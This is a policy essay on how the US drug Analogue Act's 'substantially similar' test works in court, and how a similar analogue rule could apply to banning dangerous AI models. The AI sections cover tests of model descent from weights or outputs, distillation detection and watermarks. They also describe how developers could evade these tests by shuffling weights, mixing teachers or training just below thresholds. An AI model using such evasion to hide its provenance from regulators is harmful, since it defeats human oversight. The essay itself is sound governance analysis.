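The two-part reading protects coffee drinkers but leaves a large gap. JWH-018, an early synthetic cannabinoid, has effects similar to those of marijuana. As Gorsuch (2015) points out in *United States v. Makkar*, the DEA has acknowledged that the drug's structure is unrelated to that of THC, marijuana's main active ingredient. JWH-018 therefore could not be an analogue of THC, however strong its effect. The DEA had to list JWH-018 by name, which it did effective March 2011, before prosecutors could treat XLR-11 as an analogue of it.

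Prosecutors also cannot prove that a drug's structure is similar to a listed drug's by proving that its effect is. Iqbal Makkar and Gaurav Sehgal ran a convenience store in Oklahoma that sold incense containing a synthetic cannabinoid. The judge at their trial told jurors that if the two men knew the incense had an effect similar to marijuana's, jurors could infer that they also knew its structure was similar to that of JWH-018. Gorsuch, then an appeals judge and now on the Supreme Court, reversed the convictions. He noted that Tylenol and aspirin both relieve pain, but most scientists do not put them in the same chemical group.

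The court also did not decide whether the Act allows the government to compare a substance with one listed drug for structure and a different one for effect, as prosecutors had done with the incense. If the Act does allow this, a compound could be an analogue without resembling any single listed drug in both respects.

### Two atoms apart

Congress ordered GHB, a depressant, into Schedule I in 2000 because criminals had used it to drug their victims. The industrial solvent 1,4-butanediol also puts people to sleep. In 2001 federal prosecutors charged two men with selling the solvent for people to take, one of them from a health food store in New York. *United States v. Roberts*, a 2004 decision of the Second Circuit, another federal appeals court, records what the chemists said about the two molecules.

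GHB and 1,4-butanediol are both chains of four carbon atoms with oxygen and hydrogen attached. They differ at one end, where GHB has an oxygen atom and 1,4-butanediol has two hydrogen atoms instead.

| | GHB | 1,4-butanediol |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms | 4 carbon, 8 hydrogen, 3 oxygen | 4 carbon, 10 hydrogen, 2 oxygen |
| Chemical type | Acid | Alcohol |
| Shape in three dimensions | Chain folds over on itself | Chain is straight |
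| After someone swallows it | Already GHB | Body turns it into GHB in two steps |

The DEA's expert put flat diagrams of the molecules side by side, and they looked almost identical. He argued that the part of the molecule that differs affects how the substance behaves, not its structure. Two chemistry professors testified for the defence that acids and alcohols are fundamentally different categories, and that the molecules have different shapes and give very different readings on an instrument chemists commonly use to classify substances.

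Drinking alcohol and the acid in vinegar illustrate the difficulty. They differ by the same swap, one oxygen atom for two hydrogen atoms, so they look closely related by atom count, but they are very different to drink. The experts in *Roberts* agreed on every fact in the table and disagreed only about which facts mattered.

The trial judge dismissed the charges because he thought an ordinary person could not be expected to know the answer if scientists could not agree on a method. The Second Circuit reinstated them. It held that 1,4-butanediol was "manifestly" similar to GHB because the two differ by only two atoms and the body turns 1,4-butanediol into GHB. The court doubted that a two-atom difference would always be small enough, since a single atom can transform a molecule, and it did not decide whether turning into a listed drug in the body would be enough by itself.

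The result is sensible, but the court's reasoning relies on what the molecule turns into in the body, which is a fact about its effects rather than its structure. Without that fact, the court might not have been able to say which side's chemistry was right. The Eleventh Circuit had faced an even starker example in 2002, in a case about GBL, a chemical that has no effect until the body converts it into GHB. That court also rejected the defendants' claim that the law was too vague.

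### How does a jury decide?

Each side hires chemists, and the jury chooses between them. Software can score how many features two molecules share, but the Act sets no minimum score, and different scoring methods give different answers. One of the DEA's own chemists conceded in *Forbes* that reputable scientists disagree even on the method. In a later ruling on an appeal by a defendant named Lawton (reproduced by FindLaw), the Second Circuit said that the Act does not require any particular kind of evidence. The government had offered an expert's report comparing one stimulant with another, and the court treated it as the sort of evidence a jury could rely on.

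In the Zencense trial, the government's chemist compared XLR-11 with JWH-018 by looking at each molecule "as a whole". The two have the same core. XLR-11 has an extra fluorine atom in its tail, and a much smaller ring with four carbon branches in place of JWH-018's bulky pair of rings. The chemist considered neither difference significant. A pharmacologist then testified that the differences made XLR-11 stronger, partly because fluorine slows its breakdown in the body.

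The jury convicted the company's owners, Benjamin Galecki and Charles Burton Ritchie, of trafficking in XLR-11. But it acquitted them over an earlier ingredient, AM-2201, even though AM-2201 is JWH-018 with the fluorine atom added and so resembles JWH-018 much more closely than XLR-11 does. The jurors may have thought AM-2201 was not an analogue, or they may have doubted what the owners knew about it at the time. Juries do not give reasons, so other sellers could not tell from the acquittal whether AM-2201 was an analogue.

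A guilty verdict gives little more guidance, because it establishes only that the prosecution proved its case against these defendants on this evidence. Another jury, hearing different chemists, may decide that the same compound is not an analogue. The DEA cannot settle the matter by announcing its opinion either. In *Roberts*, prosecutors pointed to statements by Congress and the DEA about 1,4-butanediol. The Second Circuit noted the argument that such statements would give no real notice because the Act leaves the decision to the courts, but it did not rule on the point.

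Appeals courts could in principle build up a body of rules, but their rulings come too late to help much. Federal agents raided a Zencense warehouse in July 2012. The DEA put XLR-11 in Schedule I in May 2013, and the Ninth Circuit did not rule until December 2023. When the defendants asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, the government's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (Prelogar, Argentieri and Romano, 2024) argued that the question was losing importance because XLR-11 had been on the list for more than a decade.

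### Is "substantially similar" too vague?

The Constitution forbids criminal laws so unclear that ordinary people must guess what they prohibit, or that let police and prosecutors enforce them arbitrarily. The Analogue Act failed both tests in *Forbes*, though the facts were unusual.

Prosecutors accused Damon Forbes and others of distributing AET (alphaethyltryptamine). The Upjohn company had sold AET as an antidepressant in the 1960s, until doctors discovered its toxic side effects. The defendants had allegedly bought it by mail from a chemical company that was still selling it openly. Prosecutors said that AET was an analogue of two Schedule I hallucinogens, DMT and DET.

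The DEA's chemists contradicted each other at the hearing. Frank Sapienza testified that the three compounds were similar because they were all tryptamines with some hallucinogenic and stimulant activity. Roger Ely testified that they were not similar, because a nitrogen atom is bonded to one carbon atom in AET and to three in the other two. Prosecutors had declined to charge Forbes in 1990 because of Ely's view, and Forbes had obtained a copy of his report. In 1992 the same office charged him for the same conduct. According to Babcock, nothing had changed except the prosecutors and "their hand-picked DEA chemists".

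Babcock dismissed the case. Forbes could not have worked out in advance whether AET was illegal, and he had good reason to think it wasn't. None of the defendants was an underground chemist designing a new drug, which was the conduct Congress had described. Babcock struck down the Act only as it applied to AET. The DEA put AET in Schedule I the following year.

Other courts have usually distinguished or rejected this reasoning. In a 1996 decision published by Justia, the Eleventh Circuit rejected the argument of defendants who relied on *Forbes*. The Second Circuit held in *Roberts* that expert disagreement does not matter when the similarity is obvious, though it might in a closer case. It also noted that the human-consumption requirement limits arbitrary enforcement and that the Act's wording is not limited to newly designed drugs.

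In *Galecki*, the Ninth Circuit tried to clarify "substantially similar". It said two molecules must be alike "to a large degree or in the main", meaning that they share most of their atoms, arrangement and bonds. That is a little clearer, but a chemist still cannot tell from it how much of a molecule to change to stay outside the Act. The court's better argument was that the other requirements narrow the crime. Many compounds may have a structure similar to JWH-018's, but far fewer also have its effect, and fewer still are sold by people with the knowledge the crime requires.

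The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers has argued that the Act gives no fair notice about XLR-11 or its close relative UR-144. The defendants in *Galecki* told the Supreme Court that the lower courts had disagreed about this problem and had not solved it (*Galecki Cert. Petition* (2024)).

Some judges share their doubts. Gorsuch compared the Act with a federal sentencing law that listed certain violent crimes and then added others that resembled them. The Supreme Court struck down the second part of that law in 2015, after years of trying to work out what counted as similar. Gorsuch warned that courts might end up in the same "analytical swamp" over analogues. The Fourth Circuit later said in Larson's appeal, reproduced on FindLaw, that the vagueness question might deserve attention in an appropriate case, but Larson had not raised it at trial.

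The courts have therefore mostly upheld the Act by looking at what the defendants did. People who hide stock, mislabel shipments and change ingredients whenever the DEA lists one cannot easily claim they had no warning. This is a reasonable answer in a criminal trial, but it doesn't help someone acting in good faith tell which drugs the Act covers.

### What must the defendant know?

Babcock had also relied on his belief that a defendant could be guilty without knowing that the substance resembled an illegal drug. The Supreme Court rejected that reading in *McFadden v. United States* (2015, available on FindLaw).

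Stephen McFadden supplied "bath salts", white powders with effects like those of cocaine or methamphetamine, to a video store in Charlottesville, Virginia. He sold them under names such as "Speed" and "The New Up". Some labels listed controlled drugs and stated, in wording borrowed from the Act, that the product contained no analogues of them. The trial judge told the jury that it could convict if McFadden had knowingly distributed a substance with the relevant effect and meant people to consume it.

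The Supreme Court held that this was not enough. The CSA punishes people who knowingly deal in a controlled substance, and Congress had told courts to treat analogues in the same way. Prosecutors can prove the necessary knowledge in either of two ways:

- The defendant knew that the substance was illegal under the CSA or the Analogue Act, even without knowing what it was.
- The defendant knew the features that make it an analogue, meaning its structure and its actual or intended effect, even without knowing that the Act existed.

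A street dealer can be guilty in the first way without knowing any chemistry, and a chemist who doesn't know the law can be guilty in the second. A shopkeeper who knows neither the law nor the chemistry is not guilty. This distinction mattered to Makkar and Sehgal because the trial judge had wrongly kept the jury from hearing that they offered to let state officers test their incense and to stop selling it until the results came back.

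Chief Justice John Roberts agreed with the result but thought the Court had made one part too easy for prosecutors. In his view, somebody who knows a drug's name may still not know that it is controlled. He asked readers which of two cough suppressants, dextromethorphan and hydrocodone, is a controlled substance. (It is hydrocodone.)

Few defendants admit what they knew, so prosecutors use their behaviour to prove it. In *Galecki* they showed that Zencense kept secret storage units in case of a raid and imported XLR-11 from China under false labels. A sales employee testified that "we were just staying one step ahead of legality". The jury could also convict if the owners had been aware of a high probability that the drug was illegal and had deliberately avoided finding out, so refusing to consult a chemist does not by itself protect a seller.

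Several courts have used *McFadden* to answer complaints about vagueness. The Ninth Circuit (2015), for example, upheld a conviction because the trial court had already required proof that the defendant knew he was dealing with analogues. But knowledge of a fact does not make the legal test clearer. A chemist may know a molecule's exact structure and still be unable to predict whether a jury will find it "substantially similar" to a listed drug. As Prelogar and colleagues acknowledge, the Supreme Court itself said that if "substantially similar" had no settled meaning, requiring more knowledge from defendants would not cure that.

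### Banning a whole family

Brisson (2020), a law review note on synthetic drugs, lists these case-by-case disputes between experts among the main difficulties in enforcing the Act and recommends banning whole classes of drugs. The DEA had already done this in February 2018, when it used its temporary scheduling power to put a class of "fentanyl-related substances" in Schedule I.

The order described the class by reference to the fentanyl molecule, which has a ring of six atoms at its centre. On one side of this ring is a short chain that ends in a second ring. On the other side is a nitrogen atom that carries a third ring and a short tail. A compound belongs to the class if a chemist could get to it from fentanyl by making one or more of these changes:

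1. Swap the ring at the end of the chain for a different single ring.
2. Attach certain small groups of atoms to the chain or to the ring at its end.
3. Attach certain small groups to the central ring.
4. Swap the ring on the nitrogen atom for another single ring of the same general type, known as aromatic.
5. Swap the tail for another tail from the same chemical family.

A chemist can check a compound against this list without asking whether it is "similar" to anything, and prosecutors do not have to prove what the compound does. The changes can be combined, so the class contains thousands of compounds, most of which nobody has ever sold.

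The order was hard to replace because it covered so many compounds. A permanent rule requires findings about abuse and medical use, and no evidence exists for many of these substances. The Congressional Research Service suggests this is why the DEA never started proceedings to list the class permanently. Congress extended the order on February 6, 2020, and several more times after that, the last time to September 30, 2025. The emergency measure had lasted almost seven and a half years when President Trump signed the HALT Fentanyl Act on July 16, 2025, which made the ban permanent and used the same structural description.

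Critics object, with good reason, that the class is bound to include compounds that are harmless or could become medicines. A small change to an opioid can reverse its effect. Naloxone, the medicine that revives people after an overdose, differs from the painkiller oxymorphone only in one short side chain. The DEA has made this mistake before, with benzylfentanyl and thenylfentanyl.

The HALT Fentanyl Act simplified some of the rules for research on the class. But a company has less reason to look for a medicine among compounds already in Schedule I. If a compound proves harmless, the DEA and HHS can remove it from the schedule through the ordinary process, which took decades to make any progress on marijuana.

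The ban can also produce prison sentences that do not match a drug's danger. Federal law imposes a five-year minimum for 40 grams of a mixture containing fentanyl, but for 10 grams if it contains a fentanyl analogue, as the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. McCray and Criminal Sentences for Fentanyl Analogue Offenses* explains. The HALT Fentanyl Act applies the lower threshold to the whole class, so a trafficker could get a longer sentence for a weaker drug in that class than for the same weight of fentanyl.

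Supporters can answer that almost nobody buys an untested fentanyl relative on the street for a harmless purpose, and that waiting for evidence about each compound means waiting for people to die of it. This argument is persuasive for compounds that traffickers sell, but it does not justify keeping a compound in Schedule I after tests have shown it is inactive.

Some members of Congress wanted a scheme between class listing and the Analogue Act. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Stop the Importation and Trafficking of Synthetic Analogues Act of 2017*, which did not become law, would have created a sixth list, Schedule A. Schedule A would have covered substances with a structure substantially similar to that of any scheduled drug and an "actual or predicted" effect on the nervous system. The Attorney General would have judged the similarity before anyone faced trial, so sellers could have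 checked a published list. But the government could have banned a compound based on a prediction about its effect.

### Names, classes and analogues compared

Lawmakers who want to ban something that does not exist yet can choose between these methods or combine them.

| | Named listing | Class listing | Analogue standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Usually months or years; one or two months in an emergency | The same for the class, then immediate for each new member | Immediate |
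| Fair warning | Clear to anyone who knows what the compound is | Clear to a chemist | Unclear for borderline compounds until a jury decides |
| Reach | One compound and its minor variants | Every compound that fits the description | Any compound close enough to a drug in Schedule I or II |
| What the government must show at trial | The compound is the one listed | The compound fits the description | Similar structure, an actual, claimed or intended effect, and human consumption |
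| Likely mistake | Misses the next compound | Bans harmless compounds | Leaves honest people guessing |

The analogue standard already applies when a new drug appears, but the government still has to find the seller, hire experts and win a trial. A legitimate company may abandon a harmless product long before then because it cannot predict the verdict. Listing a drug by name is slower, but everyone then knows at once that it is controlled. Listing a whole class of drugs is the best compromise when chemists understand which parts of a molecule matter, as they largely do for fentanyl.

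Each new listing also gives prosecutors another drug to use for comparison, so the Analogue Act's reach grows with the schedules. XLR-11 was an analogue of JWH-018 until the DEA listed XLR-11 in 2013. After that, a new compound could be an analogue of XLR-11 even if it was too different from JWH-018 to count as similar. A few such listings could extend the ban to compounds that Congress would never have recognised as similar to the original drug.

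These rules do not cover a drug that has a familiar effect but an entirely new structure. Isotonitazene, an opioid that the DEA banned in 2020, has a different core structure from fentanyl, so the 2018 class order did not cover it. The Analogue Act could cover it only because the schedules already included an older nitazene with a similar structure. A drug from a family with no listed members would stay legal until the DEA noticed and listed it.

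## When would two AI systems count as substantially similar?

Congress could write an analogue rule for AI by adapting the two-part test that most courts apply to drugs. An unlisted system would count as an analogue if its structure was substantially similar to a listed system's and its dangerous capabilities were substantially similar or greater.

Capability evaluations would provide the evidence on whether two systems have similar effects. Testers could give both systems the same tasks, harness and computing budget, then compare the results. Structural similarity is harder to judge, because AI researchers have no agreed equivalent of a molecule's atoms and bonds.

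### What is a model's structure?

One possible test is whether two systems share an architecture, meaning the number of layers in the network, their width and how they connect. But unrelated developers often use the same architecture. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) examines 21 models that share the architecture of Meta's Llama-7B. Companies and non-profits had trained six of them from scratch, and the other 15 were modified versions of those six. A rule based on architecture would treat all 21 as similar, and a developer could avoid it by adding a layer.

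A regulator could instead compare the weights directly, but the result depends heavily on how it measures similarity. Such a comparison caused a public dispute in South Korea in January 2026, during a government competition to fund models that Korean companies had built from scratch. According to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, a chief executive named Ko claimed that Upstage's model derived from a Chinese one, GLM-4.5-Air. He had compared one small group of weights and found 96.8% similarity in certain sections.

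*solar vs glm*, a technical analysis of the claim, repeated the comparison after subtracting each group's average. The similarity fell to about 0.01 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. A model derived from GLM scored about 1.0, and an unrelated model scored about 0.02. Upstage also disclosed its full training record and stayed in the competition. The dispute resembles the one between the chemists in the 1,4-butanediol case, except that the AI researchers could check their measure against models already known to be related or unrelated.

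If shared training data were the test, almost all AI systems would count as substantially similar, because developers draw on much of the same text. Shared data is also a poor guide to whether one model was derived from another. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* that independent models trained on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its derivative.

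Training compute measures how much work went into a model. It is a poor test of whether two models are similar, just as molecular weight is for two drugs. The level of capability it indicates also changes over time. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, gives the example of a simple image classifier that cost $1,000 to train to 93% accuracy in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

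The best candidate for a test of substantial similarity is descent, meaning that someone made the new system from the listed system's weights. The developer usually knows this, and outsiders can often test it. Drug law has no equivalent, because a molecule's identity doesn't depend on how it was made. Chemists can make exactly the same compound from different ingredients.

### How a test for descent works

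A developer normally starts a new model with random weights. The weights are arranged in small components called hidden units, whose order within a layer is arbitrary. Fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) changes the weights but not the order of the units, so unit 1 of a fine-tuned model still resembles unit 1 of its parent. Two models with separate random starts would match in this way only by chance.

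Suppose that a listed model has one layer with four units, and each unit has a single weight. These numbers are invented:

| | Listed model | Suspect A | Suspect B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Unit 2 | −0.4 | −0.5 | 0.8 |
| Unit 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.6 |
| Unit 4 | −0.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| Total difference from the listed model | | 0.4 | 2.8 |
| Orders that fit at least as well, out of 24 | | 1 | 12 |

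Both suspects contain the same four numbers, so a comparison that ignored order could not tell them apart. The tester adds up the unit-by-unit differences between each suspect and the listed model, then repeats the sum for all 24 possible orders of the listed model's units. For suspect A, only the original order gives a total as low as 0.4. An unrelated model would produce that result by chance about one time in 24. For suspect B, half of the orders fit at least as well as the original, as one would expect from an unrelated model.

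One chance in 24 is weak evidence, but the odds shrink quickly as units are added. Ten units have 3,628,800 possible orders, and a single layer of Llama 3.1-8B has 14,336 such units. Zhu and colleagues use a faster version of the test on real models. They pair each unit with its closest match in the other model, measure how well the pairs follow the original order, and combine the results from all layers.

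This gives a p-value, the probability that unrelated models would line up at least this well by chance. For Llama 2 and four models derived from it, the p-value was below 2.2 × 10^-308, roughly the smallest positive number that ordinary computer arithmetic can represent. One of the derived models, Llemma, had received further training equal to 37.5% of Llama 2's original training. For Llama 2 and four unrelated models, the p-value ranged from 0.16 to 0.88. The method identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible pairs of the 21 models.

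Someone trying to hide a model's origin could shuffle its units after fine-tuning, which would leave its answers unchanged but make the simple test fail. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second test, which compares two parts of each layer that must be shuffled together for the model to keep working. It still detected the relationship when they replaced any one of a model's 32 main processing blocks with a version retrained from scratch. It also identified the layers Meta had used from Llama 3.1-8B to make two smaller models. The second test lacks the mathematical guarantee of the first, though its results on 141 unrelated pairs were consistent with such a guarantee.

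### What the tests cannot establish

The tests can show that two models are related, but not whether the first was built from the second, the second from the first, or both from a third. If a criminal fine-tuned a harmless public model into a dangerous one and the agency listed the result, the tests would show that the harmless original was related to a listed system. Investigators would need dates and training records to work out which came first.

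A test for descent also doesn't measure what a model can do. Zhu and colleagues trained two models on the same data with the same method, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. The tests correctly found the models unrelated, although they were as similar as separately trained models can be.

These tests need the weights, which many developers keep secret. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, developed a test that needs only the models' outputs. They give two models random snippets of text and count how often both predict the same next word or word fragment. They conclude that the suspect model is derived from the supposed parent if its predictions match the parent's significantly more often than those of any of several control models.

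On two collections with more than 600 models in total, 90 to 95% of the models the test flagged were true derivatives, and it found 80 to 90% of all the derivatives. That is accurate enough to justify a demand for a model's weights but not a conviction, since five to ten of every 100 flagged models were not derivatives. The researchers acknowledge that heavy modification weakens the test, and they did not try it on models whose origin someone had deliberately hidden.

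Kuditipudi and colleagues get stronger evidence from answers alone when they know the order of the original model's training data. Models retain recent examples better than earlier ones, and a derivative inherits this pattern. The p-value was about 10^-8 or lower for all but six of more than 40 fine-tuned models. An agency could require the developer of a listed model to hand over the model's training order. If a suspected derivative might have several ancestors, the method in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) produces a list of probable ones with a controlled error rate.

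### Five systems beside one listed model

Suppose that an agency has listed a model because it can break into well-protected computer networks, and that "structure" means descent from the listed model's weights.

| System | Similar structure? | Similar effect? | Analogue under the two-part test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed copy | Yes | Usually, unless the compression was severe | Usually |
| Fine-tuned version | Yes | Could be stronger, weaker or unchanged | Depends on the evaluation |
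| Smaller model trained on its outputs | No | Possibly | No |
| Independently built model with equal capability | No | Yes | No |
| Same weights in a stronger harness | Identical | Greater | Yes, unless the listing already covers the weights in any harness |

Developers compress a model by storing its weights less precisely or by cutting parts out. Meta cut smaller models from Llama 3.1-8B that are clearly its descendants, but one has only about an eighth as many weights. A model cut down that far might no longer be able to break into anything, in which case the effect requirement would rightly exclude it.

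A model fine-tuned to write recipes and one fine-tuned to remove its safeguards can descend from the same base model, so the agency can tell them apart only by evaluating them. If the agency lists a model's weights in any harness, the listing already covers those weights in a stronger one.

A model trained on the listed model's outputs is harder to classify. Distillation passes on skills without copying any weights, so Zhu and colleagues count the result as independent. Congress could define descent to include distillation, but the evidence would be weaker. In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained 24 small models on the outputs of known teachers, kept the 19 that training improved, then tried to pick each one's teacher from four candidates. When they measured only the probability each student assigned to the candidates' answers, they usually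 chose wrongly and never identified OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. When they compared each student with an earlier version of itself, they identified the right teacher every time.

An agency would therefore need an earlier version of the suspect model, or something close to it. The method also assumes that each student model had only one teacher, but a developer trying to evade a ban could train a student on a mix of outputs from several.

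The developer of a listed model could make detection easier by planting a mark in its outputs. In *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), researchers found such a mark in 79 to 81% of texts written by models distilled from a marked teacher, and wrongly flagged 1.3 to 1.4% of texts from models whose teacher had no mark. In *The Shape of Ownership* (2026), a mark attached to maths problems carried over to the student even when only 5% of its training examples came from that subject. The student gave marked answers to 57 of 100 test questions, and 22 were enough to count as detection. But the developer has to plant the mark before anyone copies the outputs, and Rawat and colleagues warn that later training can often weaken or remove it.

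The two-part test would miss an independently built model, which may be just as dangerous as the listed one. The Fable 5 episode suggests that such misses would be common, because a rule based on descent would not have covered the rival models that, by Anthropic's account, could write the same attack.

### How much descent is enough?

A system can also take one part from a listed model and the rest from elsewhere. In the same competition, South Korea's science ministry eliminated a team led by Naver Cloud on January 15, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Naver, NC consortiums eliminated from gov't AI foundation model competition* (2026). Naver had scored well, but it had used pretrained weights from Alibaba's Qwen for its vision encoder, the part that turns images into signals the model can process.

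The Korea Herald's *Korea’s sovereign AI push stumbles over ‘from scratch’ rule* reports that the ministry required developers to reset such weights and retrain them. Naver replied that it had designed the rest of the system itself and could replace the encoder at any time. Other engineers pointed out that the whole industry reuses such parts. In *Sovereign AI and the limits of autonomy*, Yoo asks what independence can mean when nobody builds a meaningful AI system in isolation.

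The ministry's rule was clear and made sense for a programme meant to reduce dependence on foreign technology, but it would be a poor rule for a ban based on danger. If a new system used a vision encoder from a model that is good at hacking, the agency would probably learn little from that about whether the new system can hack. The test in an AI statute should therefore be whether the inherited part contributes to the dangerous capability, even though that is harder to determine.

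### Should Congress drop the structural part?

The structural requirement in drug law keeps coffee and alcohol from becoming analogues of controlled drugs. An equivalent requirement in AI law, that a system descend from a listed one, would mainly protect the second company to build a dangerous model. If an agency listed the first superintelligent system, a rival that had trained its own from scratch could carry on until the agency listed that one too. This would defeat the purpose of a ban on superintelligence, so descent should not be required in every case.

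Removing it would make the law harder to obey. A company knows whether it started from somebody else's weights, but it cannot know exactly what a training run will produce. It might train a model in good faith and discover afterwards that the model matches a listed one. A model that was legal when the company released it could also come to match a listed one because a stranger wrote a better harness for it. The coffee problem would return too, since any good coding model has some skill at finding security flaws.

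The best solution is to let either descent or effect bring a system under control, with different consequences for each. Most courts have rejected a similar, literal reading of the Analogue Act for drugs. A descendant of a listed model would need a licence from the start, unless its maker showed through testing that the dangerous capability was gone. An independently built model would come under control only after the agency had tested it and published a finding of a specific danger, not of general ability. Developers would have to test their models during training and report the results. They would be punished for hiding a result or continuing after a finding, but not for an unexpected discovery.

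Even a rule based on descent does not always give fair warning. Llemma descends from Llama 2 through another model, Code Llama, and somebody who downloads the latest version of a model may not know all the models it came from. A criminal offence should therefore require proof that the defendant knew of the link to a listed model, or knew that the system was illegal. The presumption against descendants belongs in licensing, and in a criminal trial the prosecution would still have to prove that the system was dangerous.

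The FDA already makes this kind of comparison before a product goes on sale. In *Defining “Frontier AI”*, a guide for the Institute for Law & AI, Van Arsdale and Frazier (2023) point out that the FDA approves generic medicines by comparing their composition and risk with those of approved drugs. A manufacturer that shows sufficient similarity gets a less rigorous review. Van Arsdale and Frazier see a parallel with defining frontier AI by comparison with other models.

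However, a generic manufacturer supplies the evidence because it wants to prove that its product is similar, while the developer of a suspected AI analogue wants to prove the opposite and might withhold evidence. An agency could recreate the generic manufacturer's incentive by offering developers a quick review of any model they could show was similar to one it had already cleared. The developer would then get an answer before release instead of waiting for a jury's verdict.

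### Crisp thresholds and open standards

Katalina Hernández would probably reject any rule that relies on a phrase like "substantially similar". In *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, she argues that courts can tolerate vague terms in ordinary criminal law because society survives a wrong verdict, whereas a mistake about a system that could end civilisation would be final. She wants thresholds fixed before any harm occurs, with developers liable for crossing them regardless of intent.

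She models her proposal on nuclear arms control, which uses figures such as 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that carry 500 kg for 300 km. For AI, she suggests thresholds based on what a system can do, such as copy itself without human help, acquire resources on a large scale or deceive people systematically, but she offers these only as illustrations. She expects company lawyers to find a way around the rule if it is vague and the penalty is a fine, much as multinationals legally avoid perhaps 80% of the tax the law was meant to collect.

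Hernández is right that a ban cannot wait for the outcome it is meant to prevent, and that a company can plan around a numerical limit more easily than a descriptive one. But her tax example works against her, because knowing where the line is lets companies plan their taxes so closely. A reader who works in Tokyo commented on Hernández's own copy of the essay, *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome*, that Japan's tax authority deliberately keeps some lines ambiguous and penalises companies that exploit loopholes in bad faith. The reader added that it also publishes answers to companies' questions, so that honest taxpayers know what to do. This is one person's impression, and the reader admits that such discretion could invite corruption.

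A clear legal line gives people a reason to design something just below it, and Congress passed the Analogue Act to address this problem. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* describes a similar case in nuclear arms control. A 1967 treaty banned placing nuclear weapons "in orbit". The Soviet Union then developed a missile that travelled part of the way round the Earth but came down before completing an orbit, so it was never legally in orbit. The two countries did not agree on a better definition until 1979.

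Nvidia did the same with AI chips. After the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, the company modified its A100 and H100 chips to comply and sold them there as the A800 and H800. A year later, Commerce restricted those chips too, with a rule that took effect in less than a week. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that if companies redesigned a chip to get around the limits, "I'm going to control it the very next day".

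AI thresholds also go out of date faster than nuclear ones. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb depends on physics and changes little, but the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling. The United States had this problem when it restricted exports of powerful computers. It raised the limit from 195 million operations per second in 1991 to 85 billion by the end of 2000. By then, anyone could exceed any limit by linking ordinary computers together, but the government kept using the measure until 2006.

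An agency could update a number faster than Congress could, but perhaps not fast enough. Van Arsdale and Frazier cite estimates that an ordinary federal rule takes from six months to more than four years, although a minor change to a definition might take less time.

Another reader of Hernández's essay proposed banning the training of any model that has more than 10^12 parameters (individual weights), uses more than 10^25 FLOP or is likely to score above 86% on a general-knowledge test called MMLU. These limits are clear, but the compute limit alone would already cover the largest models on sale. The reader concedes that the limits might be far too strict, or too loose if better methods one day let someone train a superintelligence on a desktop computer.

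Capability thresholds would last longer than compute limits, but their clarity depends on the tests used to measure them. "Systematic deception" is no more precise than "substantially similar" until somebody chooses the tasks and a cutoff score. A developer can then train its model to score just below the cutoff.

Congress should therefore use both kinds of rule. Crossing a published threshold would trigger control automatically. The agency could also list a model below the threshold that had much the same dangerous capability, as long as it published its reasons before punishing anyone. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* recommends stating a rule's purpose in its text and regularly reviewing whether the rule still serves that purpose. A purpose clause would help a court decide whether the agency had used its discretion properly.

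The open standard cannot replace the threshold, because an analogue rule needs a listed system for comparison. The first superintelligent system might not be similar enough to anything on the list, in which case only a limit set in advance could stop a developer from building it. Hernández's argument is strongest here. Once that limit is set, the open standard is useful mainly against developers who try to build an equally dangerous system that stays below it.

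## Has scheduling stopped new drugs, and what could it stop in AI?

Scheduling a drug usually makes it harder to sell openly, but chemists soon offer a similar one that is still legal. When governments ban a whole chemical family, fewer new variants seem to appear, and some makers move to a different family. Almost all the evidence comes from comparing figures before and after a ban, so it shows what changed more reliably than whether the ban caused the change.

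### Synthetic cannabinoids

JWH-018 dominated the early American market for synthetic cannabinoids. It was in 76% of the 2,423 herbal products that laboratories tested and reported to the DEA in 2010, according to *The Spicy Story of Cannabimimetic Indoles*. The DEA put JWH-018 and four other compounds in Schedule I by emergency order in March 2011, and sellers such as Zencense turned to XLR-11. *“Spice”-related deaths in and around Munich, Germany* reports that at least eight similar substances also joined the German market within about three years of the first discoveries.

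British death records show this replacement continuing for years. *Legislating novel psychoactive substances* gives the yearly number of deaths linked to each compound and groups the compounds by when China, a major producer, controlled them. The table adds up the figures in each group, so a person who had taken two compounds counts twice.

| Compounds, by when China controlled them | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
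|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 9 | 18 | 20 | 8 | 5 | 7 | 0 |
| 2018 | 8 | 41 | 54 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 2021 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 50 | 81 | 100 | 10 |
| Other named compounds | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 18 | 60 | 79 | 63 | 89 | 111 | 14 |

Detections of the compounds that China controlled in 2018 fell from 54 to 5 the following year, while detections of compounds it had not yet controlled rose from 5 to 50. Controlling compounds a few at a time seems to have changed which drugs people took much more than how many people died.

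The replacement for a banned drug is sometimes on sale before the ban. MDMB-4en-PINACA had been available since 2017, but seizures increased in 2020 after two similar compounds came under international control, according to *New Psychoactive Substances Intoxications and Fatalities during the COVID-19 Epidemic*. In Britain, deaths linked to the drug rose from 11 in 2019 to 41 in 2020.

China changed its approach in July 2021 and banned cannabinoids built on any of seven core structures. British detections fell from 111 that year to 14 in 2022. A general delay in reporting deaths probably doesn't explain the fall, because the figures for ordinary cannabis were almost the same in both years (511 and 512). This is encouraging evidence for class-wide bans, but it covers only one year, and something else may have disrupted the supply.

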